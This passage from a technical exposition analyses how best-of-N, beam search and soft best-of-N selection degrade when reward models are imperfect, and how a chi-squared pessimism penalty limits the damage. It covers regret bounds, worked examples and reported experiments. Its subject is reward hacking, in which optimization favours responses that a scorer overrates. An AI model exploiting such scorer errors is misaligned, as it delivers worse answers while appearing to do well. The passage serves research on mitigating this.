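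He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, analyse a version that scores partial responses by their estimated likelihood under the base policy. It consults the reward model only at the end, to choose among the complete responses in the beam. At each step it also discards tokens that appear too rarely among the sampled continuations. Their comparator is the single best response, and they prove that

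regret ≤ P(the search loses the best response) + ε_opt + 2·√(C̄·ε²)

Here ε_opt is an upper bound on the reward model's error on the best response, and C̄ is 1 divided by the probability that the base policy generates that response.

Drawing more samples per step exponentially reduces the probability of losing the best response, but it does not change the other two terms in the formula. Suppose the best response has 40 tokens and the base policy chooses each correct token with probability 0.8. The base policy then writes the whole response only about once in 7,500 attempts, so a method that draws complete responses needs thousands of samples to find it. The number of samples that beam search needs at each step depends instead on the length of the response and the probability of its least likely token, which is 0.8 here. But finding the response with fewer samples does not make its score more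 reliable. C̄ is still about 7,500, and with ε = 0.05, √(C̄·ε²) is 4.3, which guarantees nothing on a scale from 0 to 1.

He and colleagues also prove a lower bound on regret of order √(C̄·ε²) for this algorithm when the beam holds at least two responses. In their hard case, all rewards lie between 0 and 1. For C̄ = 100 and ε = 0.05, the best response has a true reward of 1, but the reward model scores it 0.5. Every other response has a true reward of 0.75, and the reward model scores it correctly. The final selection therefore returns an inferior response whenever one is in the beam. They show that the algorithm misses the best response at least a quarter of the time, so the regret is at least 0.25/4, or about 0.06. This regret comes from underrating a good response, unlike reward hacking, which comes from overrating bad ones.

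This lower bound applies to one algorithm, and a different one can achieve lower regret on the same hard case. He et al. describe a variant that ignores the reward model and returns the response in the final beam with the highest estimated likelihood. Its regret approaches zero as the number of samples grows. The variant succeeds because all their guarantees assume prefix competitiveness, which means that at every length, the beginning of the best response is more likely under the base policy than any other beginning of that length, by a fixed margin. The best response is therefore also the most likely one.

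That assumption is information about the true reward. It cannot hold in both worlds of the two-group example, because the most likely letter cannot be the best one in both. He and colleagues also show that their search needs the assumption. In their counterexample, the base policy gives the best answer with probability 1/8 and a wrong answer with probability 7/8, and a beam of width one loses the best answer at least three-quarters of the time, however many samples it uses. The main experiments use a simulated language model and define the best output as the most likely one, so they satisfy the assumption by design. Whether the variant can get past the barrier on a real task therefore depends on how often a model's most likely answer is its best one.

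### Limits on running time

Other results on partial responses mostly concern how long it takes to sample from a target distribution that favours high final scores. They can be mistaken for ways around the barrier or for stronger versions of it.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that small errors in a learned score, which estimates how well a partial response will turn out, can build up when the score guides the choice of each token. In the paper's example, the base policy writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and any string without a c is acceptable. If the score overrates partial strings that end in a by 1 percent, the gap between the final distribution and the target grows with 0.01 times the square root of the length, so the error is minor for 100 letters and severe for 10,000.

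Their remedy is an algorithm that sometimes backtracks, deleting its latest token and trying again. If it has the exact final reward for every complete response, it can get as close to the target as desired in time that grows polynomially with the response's length. Errors in the partial scores then only slow the algorithm down. They note that without the exact final reward, convergence to the target "is impossible", although backtracking still prevents the errors from building up. A designer who faces the barrier does not have this exact reward. They also show that a small mean-squared error in the partial scores is not enough for any algorithm that must finish in a reasonable time to achieve a useful guarantee.

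*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) finds a similar division between fast and slow cases. It studies sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial responses in parallel and repeatedly replaces low-scoring ones with copies of high-scoring ones. The running time depends on the *Bellman error*, which measures how inconsistent the scores are from one step to the next. If the Bellman error is η, the score of a partial response and the average score one step later differ by a factor of at most 1 + η.

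Zhu and Lu prove that, in the worst case, even a rough approximation to the target takes time of order (1 + η)^(2T/3) for a response with T steps. For T = 300, this factor is about 190 million when η = 0.1 and about 2 when η = 1/300. When the Bellman error is no larger than about 1/T, sequential Monte Carlo runs in polynomial time, so better partial scores can make an infeasible search practical.

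However, the target gives each complete response a probability proportional to its base probability times its final score, and reaching the target quickly does not correct that score. In the two-group example, every complete letter scores 0.5, so a partial score of 0.5 at every step is consistent and the Bellman error is zero. The target is then the base policy, which an algorithm can sample from by writing a single letter, but the regret is still 0.354 in both worlds.

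## Best-of-N sampling and the point where more samples hurt

The barrier limits the true reward that any selection method can reach, but a particular method can fall short of that limit. In best-of-N sampling, each extra draw raises the chance of finding a good response, but also of finding one that the reward model overrates. Once almost every batch contains a good response, more draws help less, but they keep raising the chance of including the rare responses that the reward model overrates most.

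### An example with three responses

Suppose the base policy can write only three responses to a prompt.

| Response | Probability under π_ref | True reward r* | Score r̂ | Probability × squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.5 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.00125 |
| Overrated | 0.005 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.00125 |

The last column sums to ε² = 0.0025, so ε = 0.05. Best-of-N returns the overrated response whenever the batch contains it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.995^N. It returns the ordinary response only when every draw is ordinary, which happens with probability 0.495^N, and otherwise it returns the good one. The average true reward is therefore

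0.5 · (1 − 0.995^N) + (0.995^N − 0.495^N) = 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.995^N − 0.495^N

| N | Chance of returning the good response | Chance of returning the overrated response | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

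The average true reward peaks at N = 8. A ninth draw can add a good response to a batch of eight ordinary ones, but such batches are so rare that this raises the average by only about 0.0018. It can also replace a good response with the overrated one, which lowers the average by about 0.0024. The gain halves with each further draw, while the loss barely changes.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking by such a threshold, beyond which the score keeps rising but the true reward is lower than at the threshold. A designer cannot find this threshold from the scores alone. In the example, the average score rises from 0.48 to 1.00 without changing direction at N = 8. Predicting the threshold requires further assumptions about how the true reward depends on a response's rank by score.

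### How far best-of-N can move from the base policy

The number of draws also limits how much harm the reward model's errors can do. Best-of-N can return a response y only if at least one of the N draws is y. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is at most N times the chance of success in one attempt, so

π̂(y | x) ≤ P(y is among the N draws) ≤ N · π_ref(y | x)

No response is more than N times as likely under best-of-N as under the base policy. The coverage coefficient of best-of-N is an average of these likelihood ratios, so it is also at most N. Substituting N for C(π) in the Cauchy–Schwarz limit gives

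E_π̂ [ |r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y)| ] ≤ √(N · ε²)

For ε = 0.05, this limit is 0.14 at N = 8, 0.5 at N = 100, and 1, the full width of the reward scale, at N = 400. In the three-response example, the actual average error at N = 100 is 0.23, a little under half the limit.

For a language model, replacing the coefficient of best-of-N with N overstates it by at most about a factor of two. If every response is very unlikely and no two have the same score, the coefficient is N²/(2N − 1), which is close to N/2 when N is large.

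### The best guarantee from tuning N

Huang and colleagues combine this error term with the risk that the batch is too small. For rewards between 0 and 1, their Theorem 3.1 states that if N is at least a constant times C · log(1/ε), then

regret ≲ C · log(1/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

where ≲ hides a constant factor. The first term falls as N grows and the second rises.

The proof compares best-of-N with an imaginary helper who knows the comparator's likelihood ratios w*(y) and sees the same N draws. The helper goes through the draws in order and accepts each one with probability w*(y)/M, or with certainty if the ratio exceeds a chosen cap M. The helper returns the first accepted response, or a fresh random draw if none is accepted. This procedure, called rejection sampling, imitates the comparator except in two respects:

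1. It returns responses with ratios above M too rarely. The comparator gives such responses a total probability of at most C/M, because C is the average ratio.
2. It may accept nothing, which happens with a probability of roughly exp(−N/M).

Setting M to about N/log(1/ε) makes the second problem negligible and limits the first to about C · log(1/ε)/N, which is the first term of the theorem. Best-of-N returns a draw that scores at least as high as any draw the helper accepts. Converting this comparison from scores to true rewards introduces an error of order √(C·ε²) on the helper's responses and at most √(N·ε²) on best-of-N's. Since N is larger than C here, the second error term absorbs the first.

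The two terms of the theorem balance when N is of order (C · log(1/ε)/ε)^(2/3), which gives

regret ≲ ( C · ε² · log(1/ε) )^(1/3)

Ignoring C, the logarithm and constant factors, this guarantee shrinks as ε^(2/3), while the barrier shrinks as ε. At ε = 0.01, the guarantee is therefore about 0.046 and the barrier is 0.01. Lowering the best-of-N guarantee to 0.01 would require a reward model with ε = 0.001, which is a hundredth of the mean-squared error.

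### Why no choice of N does better

The gap between 0.046 and 0.01 might come from a loose proof, but Theorem 3.2 of Huang and colleagues rules this out. It has two parts, both for comparators with good coverage, and both ignore logarithmic factors:

1. For any N above a constant, there is a case in which best-of-N has regret of order √(N·ε²), up to the width of the reward scale.
2. For every N, there is a case in which best-of-N has regret of order ε^(2/3).

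A simpler construction in the same paper shows where the first part comes from. The three-response example is this construction with N = 100. In general, the overrated response has a base probability of 1/(2N), so N draws include it at least 39 percent of the time. Because it is rare, the reward model can overrate it by √(N·ε²) and add only ε²/2 to the mean-squared error. The regret is then at least 0.39 · √(N·ε²). At N = 100 and ε = 0.05 this gives 0.197, which matches the gap between 1 and 0.803 in the example.

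The second part also relies on the loss of order 1/N that no selection method can avoid when N is small. The proof uses the earlier example with numbered responses, in which the comparator's probabilities halve at each step and the base policy's fall by a factor of four. Suppose that 2^k is about 2N and that only responses beyond number k are good. The comparator returns a good response with probability 1/(2N). The base policy returns one with probability 1/(4N²), so N draws include a good response with probability at most 1/(4N). Every selection method therefore falls short of the comparator by at least 1/(4N), even with a perfect reward model.

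Choosing a small N risks a regret of order 1/N, and choosing a large N risks a regret of order √(N·ε²). Both equal ε^(2/3) when N = ε^(−2/3). For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, this is about 22 samples and a regret of 0.046.

As with the barrier, the regret on a particular prompt may be much lower than in the worst case. In the three-response example, best-of-8 has a regret of 0.023 against a comparator that always returns the good response, which is below both ε^(2/3) = 0.14 and √(C·ε²) = 0.07. The theorem shows that no rule for setting N from ε and C can guarantee a regret near the barrier in every case.

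Huang and colleagues trace the problem to N, which both sets how widely the method searches and is the only limit on how far it follows the reward model's scores. A method with a separate penalty for departing from the base policy can reach the barrier's rate. Best-of-N is close to optimal by a different standard, its win rate against the base policy's own responses.

### A better guarantee under uniform coverage

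The difficulty with small N arose because the comparator favoured some very rare responses by a huge factor. If the uniform coverage coefficient C∞ is small, this cannot happen. Theorem 3.4 of Huang and colleagues states that for N ≥ C∞ and rewards between 0 and 1,

regret ≲ exp(−N/C∞) + √(N · ε²)

The first term now shrinks exponentially. In the proof, the helper can set the cap M to C∞, so no response has a ratio above it, and the only remaining risk is that the helper accepts nothing. Taking N to be about C∞ · log(1/ε) gives

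regret ≲ √( C∞ · ε² · log(1/ε) )

This has the same dependence on ε as the barrier, apart from the logarithm.

Right-or-wrong answers are the clearest case, because C and C∞ can then both equal 1/p, where p is the base policy's chance of being right. The exponential term, exp(−pN), is then an upper bound on (1 − p)^N, the probability that N draws contain no right answer. If p is 0.04 and ε is 0.01, the chance that 115 draws contain no right answer is about 0.009, and the error term √(N·ε²) is 0.107. The barrier's scale, √(C·ε²), is 0.05, so the guarantee is within a small factor of it.

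Theorem 3.4 is of little use when C∞ is much larger than C. In the numbered example with C = 4.3 and C∞ = 1,024, setting ε to 0.05 gives a limit of 2.8 from Theorem 3.4, ignoring constants, and 0.32 from Theorem 3.1. The barrier's scale is 0.10.

Most benchmarks in maths and multiple-choice science grade only the final answer, so they fall into the favourable case. Huang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that grading the reasoning in a proof as well as its final answer could separate the two coefficients and put best-of-N at a greater disadvantage.

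### The rise and fall in experiments

Researchers had often seen true quality fall under heavy optimization before Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI measured the effect carefully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. The gold model labelled which of two responses was better in 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They could then optimize against a small model and measure the true reward with the gold model.

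They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the *KL divergence* from the base policy. This divergence is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio over the responses that a method returns, and for best-of-N they calculated it as log N − (N − 1)/N. The gold score, measured from its value at N = 1, followed the curve

R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

where α and β are constants fitted for each reward model. The curve rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. They chose this formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to N = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, which trains the policy itself to score highly, a different curve fitted better: d · (α − β · log d).

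Larger reward models had a smaller β, so true reward fell off more slowly. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Changing the base policy made less difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher true reward. For both policies, true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

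Gao and colleagues also considered why the curve turns down. If the score were the true reward plus independent noise, and both followed bell curves, selecting higher scores would always raise the average true reward, though by less than it raised the score. The fall must therefore come from another kind of error. They suspected that optimization reaches responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores beyond the point where length helps.

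The measured losses grew much more slowly than the worst case in the theory. The loss term in the fitted curve, β·d², is β times the KL divergence, so it grows roughly with log N. Between N = 1,000 and N = 60,000 it increases by a factor of 1.7, whereas the worst-case term √(N·ε²) increases by a factor of 7.7. The two results are compatible because the theorem allows a different hard case for each N, while the experiment followed fixed reward models and averaged over many prompts.

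The gold model is only a substitute for human judgement. The researchers acknowledged that the experiment cannot detect a second gap, between the labels and what people want.

### What later experiments confirmed and revised

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of training data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached at any N.

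This peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the peaks with exact labels, and about 95 to 96 percent with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the exact ones. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. For the smallest reward model, however, the data could not distinguish √(log M) from log M. Returns diminish quickly under either formula. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only 40 percent.

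Their theory also explains the initial rise with √KL. Suppose that the true rewards of the possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Then a policy with KL divergence K from the base policy can improve the average true reward by at most σ·√(2K). The amount of data imposes a second ceiling, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about the others. If a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the two limits together are

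gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Optimizing harder than the data supports is therefore useless in this model. But the formula only sets an upper limit on the gain and does not predict that true reward will fall. To show that this limit is nearly attainable, Aouad and colleagues use a reward model that scores each response by its expected true reward given the data. Its average score always equals the average true reward, so optimizing harder against it never hurts. A fall in true reward must come from reward models whose scores are more confident than the data justifies.

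Other experiments have confirmed the rise and fall on tasks with checkable answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it for standard best-of-N on GSM8K. Huang and colleagues found that it depends heavily on the reward model. They drew about 20,000 responses to each question and ran best-of-N with N as high as 8,192. These are the changes in accuracy at N = 8,192, relative to a single random answer from the base policy Mistral-7B:

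| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −12% | −20% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +22% | +47% |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +58% | +133% |
| ARMO-RM | 8 billion | +64% | +102% |

With the weakest reward model, a developer would have used 8,192 times the computation and gotten worse answers. For some other combinations of task, policy and reward model, accuracy never started to fall within the range tested. Accuracy can therefore fall at large N, but with a good reward model the decline may start only at an N larger than any developer would pay for.

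### Soft best-of-N

One way to weaken the pull of the highest score is to choose among the candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores. *Soft best-of-N* draws N responses and returns candidate i with probability

exp(β·r̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·r̂ⱼ)

where r̂ᵢ is the candidate's score. The parameter β ≥ 0, which is unrelated to the β in the fitted curves above, sets how strongly the scores count. At β = 0 the method picks a candidate at random, and as β grows without limit it becomes ordinary best-of-N. With many draws, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) explains, it approximates an exponential tilt of the base policy, in which each response's probability is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(β·r̂(x, y)).

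For the three-response example, the average true reward under this tilt is as follows.

| β | Average true reward with unlimited draws |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.70 |
| no limit | 0.50 |

At β = 10, soft best-of-N does better with unlimited draws than standard best-of-N does at its ideal N of 8. The good response scores 0.95 and the overrated one scores 1, so the overrated one gets only e^0.5, or about 1.6, times as much weight. It therefore stays rare, while the ordinary response, which scores 0, almost disappears. At β = 100, the same 0.05 difference in score gives the overrated response 148 times as much weight, and soft best-of-N returns it more often than the good one.

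The parameter also limits the departure from the base policy. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a candidate's weight is at most e^β times that of any other, and it follows that no response becomes more than

N / (1 + (N − 1)·e^(−β))

times as likely as under the base policy. This ratio never exceeds e^β, however large N is. With β = 2 and ε = 0.05, the average error stays below √(e²·ε²), or 0.14, even after a million draws.

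Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, derive regret bounds for the method. They first convert both the scores and the true rewards to percentiles among the base policy's responses, so that a score that ranks every response correctly has no error. They then measure the remaining error by a *tilted error*,

ε²_β = (1/β) · log E_{π_ref} [ exp( β · (r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y))² ) ]

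The tilted error approaches the mean-squared error as β approaches 0, and the largest squared error on any response as β grows. In the three-response example, without converting to percentiles, the square root of the tilted error is 0.05 at β = 0 and 0.08 at β = 10, and it approaches 0.5 as β grows.

Let p* be the probability that the base policy writes a response with the highest true reward, and p̂ the probability that it writes one with the highest score. Their upper bound, against a comparator that always returns a truly best response, is

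regret ≤ √(ε²_β) · (1/√p̂ + 1/√p*) + √( 2·log(1 + (1/p̂ − 1)/N) ) + log(1/p*)/β

The first term comes from the reward model's errors, the second from the limited number of draws, and the third from choosing at random. The third term is zero for ordinary best-of-N. A smaller β reduces the first term and increases the third, so an intermediate value can give a smaller bound than best-of-N. If the reward model ranks every response correctly, the first term is zero and best-of-N has the smaller bound.

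Unlike √(N·ε²), this bound does not grow with N when applied to best-of-N, because it uses the largest error on any response. That maximum already accounts for the rare errors that a large N would uncover, so the bound's independence from N does not show that more draws are safe.

The bounds are also too loose to show which method is better. In one numerical example from Aminian and colleagues, the base policy is right 5 percent of the time, the reward model misjudges 5 percent of responses, and N is 256. The upper bound on regret is about 9.3 for best-of-N and about 5.2 for soft best-of-N at its best β, although regret cannot exceed 1 on this scale. Even a lower upper bound would not prove lower regret. Their lower bound does not resolve the comparison, because it subtracts a term for the reward model's error and is often negative when that error is large.

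Their experiments give more direct support. A language model with 1 billion parameters answered prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, and GPT-4o judged how harmless the selected replies were. With a strong reward model, ordinary best-of-N worked well, raising the harmlessness score from about 0.5 to above 0.8 as N increased to 256. With a weak one, best-of-N got worse at large N, and soft best-of-N reduced the decline. These differences were small, however, with scores staying roughly between 0.48 and 0.52. The experiments also covered a range of β values instead of fixing one in advance, and a designer who never observes the true reward cannot tell from the reward model's scores which value is best.

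Knowing ε and C does not solve this problem, because exponential weights give a poor guarantee when the mean-squared error is the only known fact about the reward model. With unlimited draws, the standard argument limits the regret to

√(C·ε²) + log(C)/β + √(e^β·ε²)

The middle term shrinks as β grows, but the last term grows exponentially with β. For C = 25 and ε = 0.01, the best compromise is a β of about 6, which gives a limit of 0.79, while the barrier's scale is 0.05. Huang and colleagues note that the exponential tilt can fail to match the barrier's rate whatever the choice of β. Their method instead uses weights that rise only linearly with the score.

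## Selection that discounts high scores on rare responses

Best-of-N sampling uses scores without adjustment, so it returns a rare overrated response as soon as it samples one. *Pessimism* means discounting high scores on responses where the reward model is likely to be unreliable. Huang and colleagues apply this principle in a selection method called InferenceTimePessimism. Its regret is at most a constant multiple of the barrier's scale, √(C·ε²), and drawing more samples does not weaken this guarantee.

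### Pessimism in learning from fixed data

Pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to make decisions from records of past decisions and cannot experiment. Suppose hospital records cover two drugs. Three patients took the first drug and all recovered, while 3,000 took the second and 90 percent recovered. A program that compares observed recovery rates would choose the first drug. But a drug that cures only 37 percent of patients would cure three out of three about one time in 20. A pessimistic program compares the lowest recovery rates that are plausible given the records, about 37 and 89 percent, and chooses the second drug.

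A developer who trains a language model on a fixed collection of human preferences has the same problem, because the collection provides little information about unusual responses. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies pessimism to this kind of training. Its first author, Audrey Huang, is also the first author of the later work on selection, which uses the same penalty at inference time.

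The training method χPO changes one line of *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a common method for training a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Let w(y) be the trained model's probability for a response y divided by the base policy's. DPO treats β·log w(y) as the model's implied reward for the response, up to a constant for each prompt, and adjusts the model to make these rewards fit people's choices. χPO uses β·(w(y) + log w(y)) instead.

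This change limits how far a mistaken reward can distort the model. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under DPO's objective can make a response up to e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as it is under the base policy. Under χPO's objective, the limit is 1 + 1/β = 11 times.

In an example from the same work, the base policy returns a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons in the training data. One is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, as are all remaining responses. The learner knows everything except which rare response is worth 1. There is a substantial chance that neither appears in the data, and the learner may then swap their values. If this happens with n = 10 and β = 0.1, DPO returns the worthless rare response 94 percent of the time and the safe one 6 percent, while χPO returns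 the worthless one 26 percent of the time and the safe one 72 percent.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues also trained a model with 1 billion parameters to summarize posts, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline's. These are the average win rates:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
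| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The two methods did about equally well under DPO's usual settings, β = 0.05 and one pass. DPO got much worse with longer training or a weaker penalty. χPO was more robust, although it also got worse after four passes at β = 0.05.

### A penalty that matches the possible error

InferenceTimePessimism applies the χ² penalty without changing the model. For a given prompt, it aims for the policy π that maximizes

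E_{y ∼ π} [ r̂(x, y) ] − β · ½ · E_{y ∼ π_ref} [ (w(y) − 1)² ]

where w(y) is now π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). The parameter β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. A larger β makes this method more cautious, whereas a larger β made soft best-of-N greedier.

The penalty equals β·(C(π) − 1)/2, and C(π) is the average of w(y) over the responses that π returns. The objective is therefore the same as

E_{y ∼ π} [ r̂(x, y) − (β/2)·w(y) ] + β/2

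The discount on each score is proportional to how many times more likely the policy makes that response. In the three-response example, a policy that always returned the overrated response would make it 200 times more likely. With β = 0.0354, the discount would be 3.54, which exceeds the response's score of 1. A policy that always returned the good response would double its probability, so the discount would be 0.035.

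The size of the discount comes from the limit on the reward model's error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy's average score can exceed its average true reward by at most √(C(π)·ε²). The square root of a product of two positive numbers is never more than their average, so

√( C(π)·ε² ) = √( β·C(π) · ε²/β ) ≤ (β/2)·C(π) + ε²/(2β)

Subtracting this from the average score gives a guaranteed minimum for the true reward:

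J(π; x) ≥ E_{y ∼ π} [ r̂(x, y) ] − (β/2)·C(π) − ε²/(2β)

The last term is the same for every policy, so maximizing the penalized score also maximizes this guaranteed minimum. Similarly, the pessimistic program chose the drug with the higher plausible minimum.

### Weights that rise linearly with the score

To find the best policy, consider a small increase in w(y) for one response. Per unit of base probability, it adds r̂(x, y) to the average score and β·(w(y) − 1) to the penalty. Probabilities must sum to 1, so an increase for one response requires a decrease for another. At the optimum no such exchange can help, so the net gain must be the same number μ for every response that the policy returns:

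r̂(x, y) − β·(w(y) − 1) = μ

Solving for w(y) and writing λ for μ − β gives w(y) = (r̂(x, y) − λ)/β. This would be negative for a response that scores below λ, so the policy never returns such a response. The solution is

π_β(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · relu( (r̂(x, y) − λ)/β )

where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The threshold λ takes the value that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

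In the three-response example, ε² is 0.0025, and a comparator that always returns the good response has C = 2. The choice of β that gives the best guarantee is √(ε²/C), or 0.0354. If the ordinary response falls below the threshold, then

0.5·(0.95 − λ) + 0.005·(1 − λ) = 0.0354

which gives λ ≈ 0.880.

| Response | Probability under π_ref | Score r̂ | Weight w | Probability under π_β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
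| Ordinary | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.97 | 0.983 |
| Overrated | 0.005 | 1 | 3.38 | 0.017 |

The average true reward under π_β is 0.983 + 0.5 × 0.017, or about 0.992. Best-of-N reaches 0.98 at its ideal N of 8 and falls to 0.50 at N = 1,000. Because π_β does not depend on N, more samples bring InferenceTimePessimism's average true reward closer to 0.992 instead of lowering it.

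A response's weight depends on its score, not on the probability of its exact wording. This matters because almost any long response is extremely rare on its own. Suppose a million different letters all score 0.95 and together make up half of the base policy's output. Each then gets a weight of 1.97, just as the single good response did. The discount becomes large only when high scores are rare, because the policy must then multiply the probability of high-scoring responses by a large factor.

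### Sampling from the penalized distribution

A designer cannot compute λ exactly without knowing the score of every possible response. InferenceTimePessimism estimates it from samples and then draws from the resulting distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1, it works as follows:

1. Draw N responses from the base policy and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ̂ at which the average of relu((r̂(x, yᵢ) − λ̂)/β) over these responses is 1.
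3. Compute M = (1 − λ̂)/β, the largest weight that any response could have.
4. Draw up to N new responses. Accept each with probability relu((r̂(x, y) − λ̂)/β)/M, and return the first one accepted. If none passes, return one further random draw.

The second step finds the threshold without trial and error. Suppose a batch of 200 contains 99 ordinary responses, 100 good ones and one overrated one, with an average score of 0.48. If every response had a positive weight, the threshold would be 0.48 − 0.0354 = 0.445. But ordinary responses score 0, which is below that threshold, so their weight must be zero. Without them, the threshold is (0.48 − 0.0354)/0.505 = 0.880. This lies between the scores of the ordinary and good responses, so it is the correct threshold. In general, the algorithm sorts the scores and removes the lowest group, repeating until every remaining score is above the recalculated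 threshold.

The last step is rejection sampling, which the best-of-N proof used only as a hypothetical procedure. With λ̂ = 0.880, M is 3.38. The algorithm rejects every ordinary response, accepts a good one 58 percent of the time and always accepts an overrated one. Overall it accepts about 30 percent of responses, so it needs between three and four draws on average. An overrated response in the first batch barely affects the outcome, because that batch only sets the threshold.

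### Reaching the barrier

The lower bound on true reward leads directly to a bound on regret. The policy π_β has at least as high a penalized score as the comparator, so

J(π_β; x) ≥ E_{y ∼ π*} [ r̂(x, y) ] − (β/2)·C − ε²/(2β)

The reward model may underrate the comparator's responses by at most √(C·ε²) on average. Therefore

regret ≤ √(C·ε²) + (β/2)·C + ε²/(2β)

The middle term is the cost of caution, and the last is the remaining risk from overrated responses. They are equal when β = √(ε²/C), and the bound is then

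regret ≤ 2·√(C·ε²)

For C = 25 and ε = 0.01, this bound on the regret is 0.10, compared with 0.79 from the corresponding argument for exponential weights. In the two-group example, no method can guarantee a regret below √(C·ε²/2), which is 0.035 for these values, so the bound is within a factor of three of the best possible.

Theorem 4.1 of Huang and colleagues extends this result from the ideal distribution to the algorithm that samples from it. For rewards between 0 and 1, if N is at least a constant times (1/β)·log(1/(β·ε)), then

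regret ≲ √(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β

With β = √(ε²/C), this again matches the barrier up to a constant. Ignoring logarithms, the required N is of order √C/ε. For C = 25 and ε = 0.01, that is about 500.

The bound holds for every larger N, a property that Huang and colleagues call scaling-monotonicity. The name slightly overstates the result, because a true reward above the guaranteed level at some N may still fall to that level as N grows.

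Some of this computation is unavoidable. Theorem 4.2 shows that any method can have a regret of order 1/N when N is below about 1/ε. A designer with ε = 0.01 who draws 20 responses therefore risks a regret of order 0.05, five times ε. Matching the barrier takes at least about 1/ε samples, so the algorithm's dependence on ε is the best possible. The theorem does not show whether the additional factor of √C is necessary.

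### Why a KL penalty is weaker

Developers more often penalize the KL divergence from the base policy, which is the average of log w(y) instead of the average of w(y). Consider a policy that always returns a response with a base probability of one in a million. The KL divergence is log(1,000,000), or about 14, while the χ² divergence is about 500,000. The reward model's error on that response can be as large as 1,000·ε, and the KL penalty is too small to offset it unless β is very large.

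The best policy under a KL penalty has weights proportional to exp(r̂(x, y)/β), the exponential tilt that soft best-of-N approximates. The two penalties compare as follows in the three-response example, with unlimited draws:

| β | Average true reward, χ² penalty | Average true reward, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.0354 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
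| 0.001 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

Either penalty works here if β is about 0.1. The χ² penalty tolerates a much wider range of β.

In other cases, no β makes the KL penalty work, as Huang, Zhan and colleagues proved for preference training. A simple example of selection shows why. Suppose the base policy produces an ordinary response with true reward 0 about 90 percent of the time, and a good response with true reward 0.1 about 10 percent of the time. The reward model scores both correctly. One response in 100 million also has true reward 0, but the reward model gives it a score of 1. Then ε is 0.0001, and √(C·ε²) is about 0.0003 for a comparator that always returns the good response.

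A large β keeps the KL-penalized policy close to the base policy, which mostly returns the ordinary response. A small β raises the weight of the good response, but it raises the weight of the overrated one far faster because its exponent is ten times as large. The best β is about 0.062, at which the policy returns the good response only a third of the time. The regret is therefore at least 0.066, about 200 times √(C·ε²). With a χ² penalty and β = √(ε²/C), the regret is about 0.00003.

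A KL penalty can also make sampling impractical. Rejection sampling needs about as many draws as the largest likelihood ratio in the target distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1, this ratio can grow up to e^(1/β) under a KL penalty, but never exceeds 1 + 1/β under a χ² penalty. With β = 0.0354, the limits are about 2 trillion for KL and 29 for χ².

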